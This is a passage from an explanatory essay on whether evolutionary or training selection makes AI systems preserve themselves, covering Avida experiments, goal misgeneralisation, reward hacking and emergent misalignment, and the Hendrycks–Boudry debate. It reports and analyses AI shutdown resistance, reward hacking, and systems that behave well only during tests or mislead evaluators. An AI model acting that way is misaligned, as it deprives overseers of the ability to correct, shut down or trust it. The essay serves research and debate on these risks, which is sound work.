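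Researchers have run versions of all three on agents that evolved in competition for survival, but mostly on traits other than self-preservation. The removal and reversal experiments in Avida examined agents' ability to compute logic functions. The foragers that Hamon and colleagues moved to small test worlds kept leaving food uneaten. The Neural MMO tournaments tested how well agents coped with unfamiliar rivals. None of the experiments described so far deliberately rewarded evolved agents for accepting their own end.

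### What happened to functions that no longer paid

In *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, Ostrowski (2005) evolved ten generalist programs in Avida by rewarding nine logic functions with extra processor time. Each program could compute six to nine of the functions, including EQU, the hardest. She then started ten populations from each program, stopped rewarding every function except EQU, and let all 100 populations evolve for thousands of generations.

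Every population became fitter, and most evolved to compute EQU tens or hundreds of times per life cycle. But only 7 of the 100 populations lost every function that was no longer rewarded. Descendants of one ancestor always kept the function OR, and descendants of another always kept both OR and AND.

Mutation had been strong enough to destroy these functions. When Ostrowski started ten new populations from the ancestor whose descendants had kept the most functions, and rewarded nothing, all ten lost every function, including EQU. The unrewarded functions had persisted because EQU depended on the same code. Ostrowski mapped the overlap by replacing each instruction in an ancestor with one that did nothing and recording which functions stopped working. Populations usually kept a function if every instruction it needed was also necessary for EQU. A function's chance of lasting fell quickly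 as the number of instructions it did not share with EQU rose.

Some of the unused functions were lost to neutral or harmful mutations, which can spread by chance or alongside a useful mutation. Selection removed others because the mutations that destroyed them helped the program, either by improving EQU at the other function's expense or by saving the time spent on useless work. Across all ten ancestors, about 36 per cent of the mutations that destroyed a function were beneficial, compared with 24 per cent of the other mutations in the same lineages.

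Bacteria can lose unused abilities in a similar way. Ostrowski recounts an experiment by Cooper and Lenski in which *E. coli* lived on glucose alone for 20,000 generations. The populations got better at using glucose and worse at using other foods, and separate populations lost many of the same abilities. Populations that had evolved higher mutation rates did not lose significantly more abilities, which suggests that most of the losses were side effects of adapting to glucose.

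By analogy, a forager's habit of fleeing predators should fade in a safe world if fleeing wastes energy and depends on wiring that does nothing else. The habit could last much longer if the forager uses the same wiring to find food. Its persistence would then reflect how the forager's network is built and would not be evidence that the forager cared about survival.

An experimenter also has to remove the pressure completely. In *Context matters*, Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015) gave Avida's programs a signal for attracting mates and varied how strongly other programs preferred the best signaller. In populations that still had to signal to mate, signalling disappeared completely only when the preference did, and even a modest preference maintained it. Similarly, an occasional predator might maintain caution indefinitely in a world with plentiful food, and an experimenter who overlooked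 the predator could wrongly conclude that the caution had become entrenched.

### When mutation favours robust genomes

Mutation degrades traits that selection no longer protects. But while a trait is still useful, a high mutation rate can favour genomes that mutation rarely damages. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke et al., 2001) demonstrated this in Avida. Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations, each pair from a different ancestor, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the population with less mutation produced a program that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two programs in each of these pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one always won once the rate was high enough.

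A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program makes w copies in a given time, each copy contains U mutations on average, and a share d of mutations is fatal. If mutations occur independently, the number of working copies is

w × e^(−Ud)

Let the fast program have w = 1.5 and d = 0.8, and the slow one w = 1.0 and d = 0.4.

| Mutations per copy, U | Working copies, fast program | Working copies, slow program |
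|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The fast program always makes more copies, but at high mutation rates too many of them are broken. The word "flattest" comes from a common picture of evolution in which height represents fitness and each step sideways is a mutation. Caltech's account compares the fast programs to a high, narrow peak and the slow ones to a lower, broader one. A step away from the top lowers fitness less on the broad peak. Other researchers later extended these experiments to phage, the viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

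After the pressure ends, a higher mutation rate makes an unused behaviour decay faster. But if the population evolved under heavy mutation while the behaviour was still useful, its genomes may have become robust, which would make each new mutation less likely to break the behaviour. An experimenter therefore needs to know the mutation rate both before and after the pressure is removed.

Robustness probably delays decay rather than preventing it. If a behaviour has a 2 per cent chance of breaking each generation and losing it doesn't affect fitness, half of all lineages will have lost it after about 34 generations. If robustness halves that chance, the same loss takes about 69 generations, still far fewer than the thousands in Ostrowski's runs. The robustness of an unused behaviour can also decay, because nothing maintains it.

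Heavy mutation may even make some traits easier to remove. Edlund and Adami found in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* that, in many cases, programs adapting to a high mutation rate reached a point where up to 30 per cent of mutations had no effect. The effects of separate mutations also became more independent on average, which Edlund and Adami interpret as a breakup of the links between vital parts of the genome. Ostrowski's unrewarded functions had lasted because of links between functions. If adaptation to heavy mutation loosened those links too, selection could more easily remove an unused function without harming a useful one, though neither experiment tested this combination.

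A trained neural network doesn't mutate while its weights stay fixed, so it will keep a useless behaviour for as long as it runs. Testing whether survival behaviour lasts in such a network therefore requires further training that no longer depends on survival.

### Behaviour that follows an agent into a new world

A behaviour can also outlast its purpose because an agent learned a goal that only approximated the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied learned programs that competently pursue an undesired goal, which leads to good results in training but bad ones in new situations. This can happen even if the designer rewards exactly the right thing, whereas in specification gaming the agent exploits a flaw in what the designer specified.

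In one example, an agent trained among monsters in a grid world kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The agent could have learned either of two rules: always collect shields, or collect them only when monsters are present. If monsters are present throughout training, both rules earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the second. Including a few monster-free steps in training may not help much. Suppose collecting shields needlessly lowers the reward by 0.5 points per step, but only 1 training step in 100 is free of monsters. The second rule then earns only 0.005 points more per step on average, which a noisy learning algorithm can easily miss, even though the difference is 0.5 points per step in a world without monsters.

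*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, from capability misgeneralisation, in which it acts incompetently there. The Neural MMO agents that trained in small groups and then starved in crowds fit the second description better. The distinction matters for design because some improvements help with only one of the problems. If an agent plans by predicting what its actions will do, better predictions should reduce incompetence, but they can also help an agent that has learned the wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

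The shield example is closer to self-preservation than most because shields protect the agent. But only a proxy persists, like the inherited aversion to thirst described earlier, not a general wish to continue existing.

These games are several years old but are still the standard illustration. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains the problem with another of them, in which an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the end of the level correlates closely with getting the coin, and the agent learns to head for the end. The paper adds that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then also generalise it badly. Research on language models has since turned to the related question of how far the effects of narrow training spread.

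### Training against a behaviour

Ostrowski's experiments showed that unrewarded functions could persist if EQU relied on their code, but not whether they would withstand selection against them. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski tested this in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (2015) by penalising those functions. They used the ancestor whose descendants had always kept OR and AND, and founded 100 populations for each combination of rewards and penalties.

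When populations were rewarded for performing EQU and penalised for performing OR, all 100 lost OR. When AND was penalised instead, only 47 lost it. The other 53 kept performing AND, although they lost processor time each time they did.

The size of the rewards helps explain this. Each use of EQU added 5 to a program's processor-time multiplier, and each use of AND subtracted 2. A program that performed both three times had a multiplier of 15 − 6 = 9. A mutation that stopped only AND would raise the multiplier to 15. But in the ancestor, removing any instruction that AND needed also stopped EQU. A mutation that stopped AND and reduced EQU to a single use would lower the multiplier to 5, so it would be selected against even though it removed the penalty.

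EQU increased most in populations that had lost AND, so keeping AND was a poor long-term solution. Ostrowski and colleagues found that the penalty had helped some populations escape by letting them cross what would otherwise have been a valley of lower fitness. They concluded that strong overlap between functions usually did not constrain evolution for long, because new mutations kept providing other ways to compute the same function.

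If self-preserving behaviour responded in the same way, a trainer could often remove it, but would find this hardest if a useful skill depended on it. For example, a robot that had learned to protect its battery as part of finding its way around might lose some of its navigation along with its caution. A trainer who wanted to keep the navigation might then leave some of the caution in place. (Domestication also involves selecting against some of the traits that help animals survive in the wild, and the next section discusses it.)

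### Narrow training in capable models

In language models, researchers have mostly studied how unwanted behaviour spreads from narrow training. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward function to get reward without learning the intended behaviour. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The broader concern is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

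*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks with one trained on examples without hacking. Neither version gave any misaligned answers on the main test. To look for subtler effects that this test might have missed, the researchers also measured deception on three sets of questions, and they report that reward hacking caused some misaligned behaviour. A pattern of network activity that they associate with a "toxic persona" was also stronger in the version trained to hack. They suggest that such a signal could serve as an early warning, but call the evidence suggestive.

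Other studies found stronger effects. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reported that models trained to exploit flaws in harmless tasks also showed misaligned behaviour elsewhere, including attempts to avoid shutdown. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of emergent misalignment that arose from reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for models it releases. Training that never mentions shutdown can apparently make a model resist shutdown, although the result for GPT-4o shows that the size of the effect depends on the model, the training examples and the test.

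One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which trainers tell the model to misbehave during training. This is meant to make the model associate the bad behaviour with the instruction, so that it behaves better when the instruction is absent. Two of the papers that *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites report that the method suppresses the unwanted traits in later tests.

*Conditional misalignment* argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that a model behaves well in ordinary tests but not when a prompt contains the right cue. In February 2026, Riché and nielsrolf made the related objection that this kind of dependence on context confounds the results of inoculation prompting. A similar problem arose in Avida, when programs evolved to stop copying themselves only when given the inputs that Ofria used to test them. If a model stops avoiding shutdown after remedial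 training, a tester should check whether the behaviour returns when prompts resemble the original training examples.

None of these models underwent survival selection. The experiments are relevant because they show one way carry-over could happen: training on one narrow task can change what a model does in situations the training didn't include. Survival pressure might spread its effects in the same way, but evidence about reward hacking can't establish that it does. These studies also concern how a disposition arises and how to prevent it, whereas in the reversal test an experimenter trains against a disposition that survival pressure has already produced.

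### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare agents that evolved under survival selection with equally capable agents that did not. Both groups would start with the same bodies, networks and random weights, and live in the same world.

| Group | When an agent runs out of energy | Which agents leave descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Survival-selected | It dies | Those that live long enough to reproduce |
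| Task-selected | The program refills its energy and it continues | Those that collect the most food in a fixed time |
| Random control | It continues until a scheduled death | Agents chosen at random |

The task-selected agents learn to forage, but staying alive makes no difference to their score. The experimenter would compare them with the survival-selected agents only once both groups were equally good at finding food, since a more skilled group might avoid danger better for that reason alone. The random control follows the passive runs that Yaeger and colleagues used in Polyworld, with births and deaths timed to match those in the survival-selected group.

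All the agents would then move to a new task, such as carrying objects to a marked area. The new world would contain two unfamiliar switches, one that permanently ends any agent that touches it and a decoy that does nothing. Without the decoy, the experimenter could mistake avoidance of new objects for avoidance of death. The agents would need memory and the ability to learn, so that they could find out what each switch does by watching others touch it.

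The experimenter would vary what ending does to the agent's score:

| Condition | Effect of touching the real switch | What an agent that cares only about its score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Costly | The agent loses the chance to earn more | Avoid it |
| Harmless | The agent has already earned all it can | Treat both switches alike |
| Requested | A signal asks the agent to stop, and stopping earns a bonus | Touch it |

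The costly condition shows whether agents have understood the switch, since any competent agent should avoid it there. The other two provide the real test. In each of them, the experimenter would calculate

extra avoidance = share of agents avoiding the real switch − share avoiding the decoy

and compare the survival-selected group with the task-selected one. If survival selection had produced a general preference for continuing to exist, its agents should show more extra avoidance even when ending was harmless, and some should give up the bonus when a signal asked them to stop.

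Next, the experimenter would apply the removal and reversal tests. Some populations from each group would evolve for many more generations without starvation before facing the switch. The experimenter would reward others for touching the switch on request and record how much training each group needed before nearly all its agents complied. After ending that reward, the experimenter would test the agents again, both in the new world and in surroundings like those where their ancestors had starved.

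The experimenter would have to test many independent populations, because agents within one population share ancestors and may all have inherited the same chance trait. Suppose 60 per cent of survival-selected populations avoided a harmless ending and 30 per cent of task-selected ones did. The experimenter would need about 42 populations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

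The same comparison could use language models. Both groups would begin as copies of one model, so anything it had learned from human writing about death and survival would be the same in each. In one group, training would then keep or discard copies based on whether they stayed in operation, and in the other, based only on their work. The prompts in the final test would not tell either group to survive.

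## The dispute over selection and self-preserving AI

Nobody has run the experiment just described, so the debate over whether selection will make AI systems preserve themselves has relied on theory, animal breeding and simulations. The best-known argument that it will is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He concludes that the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

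### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects variation because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI, and because groups of specialised systems often outperform a single one. He expects new systems to resemble old ones, even if they don't reproduce, because developers modify existing systems, imitate successful rivals and reuse architectures and training data.

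Finally, Hendrycks expects some systems to spread faster than others. Useful systems will, but so may those that only appear useful or are hard to switch off. In his example, a business is more likely to keep an AI it has built into its daily operations than one that is simple to deactivate.

Suppose half the AI systems in use are easy to remove and half are hard to remove. Each year users drop 30 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, and developers fill the gaps with copies of those that remain. The ratio of hard to easy systems grows each year by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. After five years 78 per cent of systems are hard to remove, and after ten years 93 per cent are, without any system trying to survive or any user wanting this result.

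The argument that selection could produce selfish AI depends on two further premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition pushes companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI and weaken safety measures.

Hendrycks also explains why he doesn't expect the usual causes of cooperation to protect people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer in return. Kin selection would make AI systems favour one another, since humans share so little inherited information with them. Hendrycks states the inequality in Hamilton's rule backwards, but the correct version supports his point, because rb can't exceed c when r is close to zero. Competition between groups can make members kind to one another but vicious to outsiders.

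The retention premise is weaker than it looks. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes the relevant objection about companies, which compete and sometimes produce offshoots but resemble their distant ancestors very little. Suppose each round of selection shifts a trait by one unit, and a share h of the accumulated shift carries over to the next version. The total shift can never exceed

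1 + h + h² + … = 1/(1 − h)

which is 2 units if h is 0.5 and 10 if h is 0.9. A copied file is almost exact, so h is close to 1 when developers modify an existing model. A model trained from scratch inherits methods and data but not weights, and a tendency to resist removal would build up across such models only if something in the reused material produced it.

### Selfishness without self-preservation

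Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people unemployed can count as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the term to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones. Selection could therefore favour selfish AI, in this broad sense, without favouring any preference for continuing to exist.

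Hendrycks accepts in an appendix that a selfish agent may do better by giving up power or by dying for its relatives, as a worker bee does when it stings an intruder. He is less careful in the main text, where he writes that an AI that does not preserve itself is by definition less likely to propagate. The reckless type in the earlier example contradicts this claim, because it died young and still took over an uncrowded world.

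The difference matters even more for software. Stopping one running copy of a model leaves every other copy intact. A program that does its job in a second and then shuts down could spread to millions of computers because it needs little computing power. Selection would favour the design without making any copy try to keep itself running.

### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich agree that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that meeting them is enough to predict which traits will evolve. They use a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest biological cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, small changes accumulate, and nobody plans the result. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from many sources, redesign whole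 systems at once, and can partly predict the effects of their changes.

Bacteria also exchange genes and still evolve resistance to antibiotics, so borrowing alone is not a strong objection. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on who does the selecting. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or prevented them from breeding, and this selection has made dogs meek and obedient. If developers similarly discard AI systems that deceive people or seek power, those traits will be a disadvantage.

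They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover breeding as well as selection in the wild, but Hendrycks's examples of selfishness, such as lions that kill rivals' cubs, come from the wild. Showing that AI meets the conditions therefore doesn't show that it will evolve the selfishness seen in wild animals.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this. He argues that people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competitive pressure more than their own values. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich also argue that nuclear power became safer despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

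These comparisons are useful but limited. Regulators can test a reactor for known kinds of failure, whereas AI can cause harm in many ways and its developers often can't explain how it works. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge both differences. Also, passengers notice crashes, but a business that benefits from a deeply integrated AI system may not see its dependence as a defect. Darwin called selection by people "unconscious" when it had no deliberate aim. In the numerical example, users made every choice and still selected for systems that were hard to remove.

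Domesticated AI systems would not necessarily be safe. An army could breed them for their ability to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. The analogy with domestication implies only that the result depends heavily on what the breeders select for.

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems "go feral" by reproducing without human supervision, and vary and compete for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably come to resist being switched off and could pose a grave danger. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, confirms that domestication can reverse, although domesticated organisms are often less able to thrive in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that very capable AI systems outside human control might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

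### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

The debate moved to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, by two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and Luc Steels, the roboticist whose robots pushed boxes to keep their charger supplied. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Citing decades of work on digital evolution, the paper claims that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

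They don't consider breeding safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that farmers mostly selected for traits that didn't affect their control over animals and plants, whereas developers will select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will also select for ways around that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

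In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds that developers have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so playing better gives it no new way to resist its operator. The example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate, but not that a more capable general agent would be as easy to control, whatever its goals.

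The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company might select for docility, and later users might select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred animals separately and for different purposes. Different aims might even prevent one selfish type from taking over.

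That reply works best if the breeders' aims really differ. If most users, for different reasons, keep systems that are hard to replace, they create the same pressure without coordinating. Calling the process domestication also doesn't make the resulting systems less harmful, as Boudry accepts when people breed AI for malicious purposes.

PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's objections in July, along with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, or phenotype, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them start reproducing on their own.

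The earlier example shows how outward tests can be both effective and fragile. Suppose developers now test every system each year and withdraw any they find hard to remove. The test catches half of the ordinary hard-to-remove systems, but none of a third type, which is easy to remove during the test and hard to remove afterwards.

| Type of system | Share users keep | Share that passes the test | Share kept overall |
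|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to remove | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Hard to remove | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Hard to remove except during the test | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Without the third type, the test would need to catch only 23 per cent of hard-to-remove systems to give the easy-to-remove ones an advantage. With the third type present, the test eliminates competing systems and the third type spreads. But if the third type starts with one system for every thousand easy-to-remove ones, it needs about 28 rounds to match their number, which gives developers time to notice the problem and change the test.

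Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* grants that developers may have to judge AI by its behaviour, but points out that breeders judged animals this way for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a language model may be able to recognise a test from its wording, while a dog usually can't tell whether a breeder is assessing it.

Boudry also denies that language models deceive people for their own benefit. He attributes their apparent deception to human writing, as researchers have done with some behaviour in survival simulations, and argues that deceiving people does not affect whether a model is copied in future. But developers choose which models to keep, and a model could affect that choice by misleading them during an evaluation. Selection could then favour deception even if it first came from human text.

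The disagreement over policy is narrower. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that delaying a useful technology also causes harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. He expects any that escape to enter a long arms race with defenders, as computer viruses have, rather than destroy humanity.

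### Measuring when an AI system can evolve

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They propose assessing five properties of the whole system, including the software around the model:

- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist in later versions;
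- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting or merging them;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales or survival favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to computers, online services, robots or institutional procedures.

The first four correspond closely to Lewontin's conditions, and the fifth affects how far a variant could spread. An assistant that keeps notes but can't copy itself would have a kind of inheritance but no reproduction. If it could also start new instances that received its notes, and users kept the most engaging instances, it would have most of what evolution requires.

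Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each system's lineage, including changes to its prompts, memories, tools and reward models. They would also bar systems from deploying themselves or acquiring cloud computing without supervision, and would require developers to test whether systems still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Lineage records could reveal a trait that ordinary tests miss, as happened when Ofria tracked lineages in Avida.

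The proposal turns a broad warning into conditions an auditor could check. However, its thresholds are bans and required safeguards, and it gives no measure of how much inheritance or variation makes a system dangerous. A company that keeps improved prompts and discards poor ones already has variation, retention and selection, but may have no trouble controlling the result.

### Each side against the digital-evolution record

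Experiments in digital evolution contradict a simple division between safe breeding and dangerous ecosystems. When Yaeger and colleagues selected Polyworld agents for neural complexity, they got agents that spun around. Floreano and Mondada selected robots for fast driving, and the robots also evolved to recharge, which is a self-preserving behaviour.

Those robots evolved to return to a charger in 240 generations, under a criterion the experimenters chose. This counts against Boudry's claim that a desire for self-preservation must be programmed directly or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection, at least if the claim extends to behaviour. Boudry could reasonably reply that returning to a charger doesn't require a desire to survive.

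Boudry and Friederich also argue that using deception to explain how selfishness evolves is circular, since an AI must already be selfish to hide its motives from a breeder. This is true of deliberate deception, but selection can favour different behaviour under test without any motive, as it did in Avida. The Avida result is the clearest case of something like deception in these experiments, and it arose because an experimenter was trying to control evolution.

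Open selection, which uses no human-set score, doesn't reliably produce self-preserving individuals either. Tierra supports Müller and colleagues on parasitism and cheating, since both appeared there without anyone selecting for them. But the parasites depended on Tierra's shared memory, which Avida lacks. Under other rules, open selection produced consumers with built-in limits on their lifespans, and organisms that killed themselves to benefit their relatives.

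These results fit Hendrycks's broad meaning of selfishness, because the organisms' deaths spread their genes. They do not support the inference that agents that reproduce without supervision will each fear death. Like the exploding organisms, a population of AI agents could be very hard to eradicate even if every member readily shut down, as long as shutting down helped its copies or relatives elsewhere.

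### What developers and programs select today

Boudry's essay answering Müller and colleagues also quotes Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on nanotechnology and AI. Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". During ordinary training, an algorithm changes a model's weights to reduce prediction errors or increase reward. A poor answer leads to a change in these weights, but the model doesn't die, and it doesn't have to find energy or avoid enemies.

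Drexler's description fits ordinary training well, but selection also happens elsewhere.

| Setting | What people or programs keep or discard | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes to a model's weights | Prediction error or reward |
| Development | Model versions, architectures and training methods | Test results and developers' judgement |
| Evolutionary coding | Whole agent programs | Benchmark scores |
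| Market | Products and services | Price, usefulness, reputation and regulation |

In the last two settings, selection does act on something like a whole system. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is an example of evolutionary coding. It keeps an archive of agent programs that use a language model to write software. As Boudry describes it, the system selects a program from the archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on benchmarks. The benchmarks include SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Programs that do well are more likely to become parents of new versions. Because the programs are themselves code, getting better at coding can help them improve their successors.

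Müller and colleagues see this open-ended search as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it breeding, because people chose the benchmarks. If his description is accurate, he is right about the selection pressure, since a program that resisted deletion but fixed no extra bugs would gain nothing by resisting. But an agent that avoided crashing or running out of time might score better, so selection could favour behaviour that kept it running long enough to finish a task.

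The same basic method could give survival a much larger role with a different score. In *Digital Red Queen*, a language model also rewrote the programs, but they scored by outlasting opponents, so they evolved to attack and defend. Whether selection favours an agent's survival therefore depends more on the score and the rules for copying than on the agent's ability to rewrite code.

Both examples still depend on people to run the search, but Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without human help. They describe this as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution. Copying alone would not meet Lewontin's conditions.

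### A reason to avoid shutdown without selection

An AI system might resist shutdown even if selection had never favoured survival. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), also by Boudry, contrasts the evolutionary argument with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have some of the same reasons to act. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An agent that understands this has a reason to keep running until it has fetched the coffee.

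Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task worth 10 points if it keeps running, and no chance if someone switches it off. Shutdown then reduces its expected score by 8 points, so an agent that cared only about its score would give up as many as 8 other points to prevent it. It would no longer have this reason to prevent shutdown once it had finished the task, or if stopping earned a large enough bonus. An evolved preference for continuing to exist could persist in both cases, which is why the experiment proposed in the previous section includes them.

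Hendrycks combines the instrumental explanation for self-preservation with the selection explanation. He says that many AI agents will develop self-preserving behaviour because they can achieve their goals only if they continue to function. Selection could then make the agents that behave this way more common. An AI system's resistance to shutdown would not by itself show which process was responsible.

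Boudry considers instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He argues that the goals people program into AI are narrow and depend on context, whereas evolved animals have persistent drives, and that an idle language model will wait for its next request. This is a good objection to the claim that every capable system permanently wants to survive. It is less effective against an agent in the middle of a long task, which has a reason to avoid shutdown if it understands that shutdown would prevent it from finishing. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, so their case for domestication doesn't answer it, even if correct.
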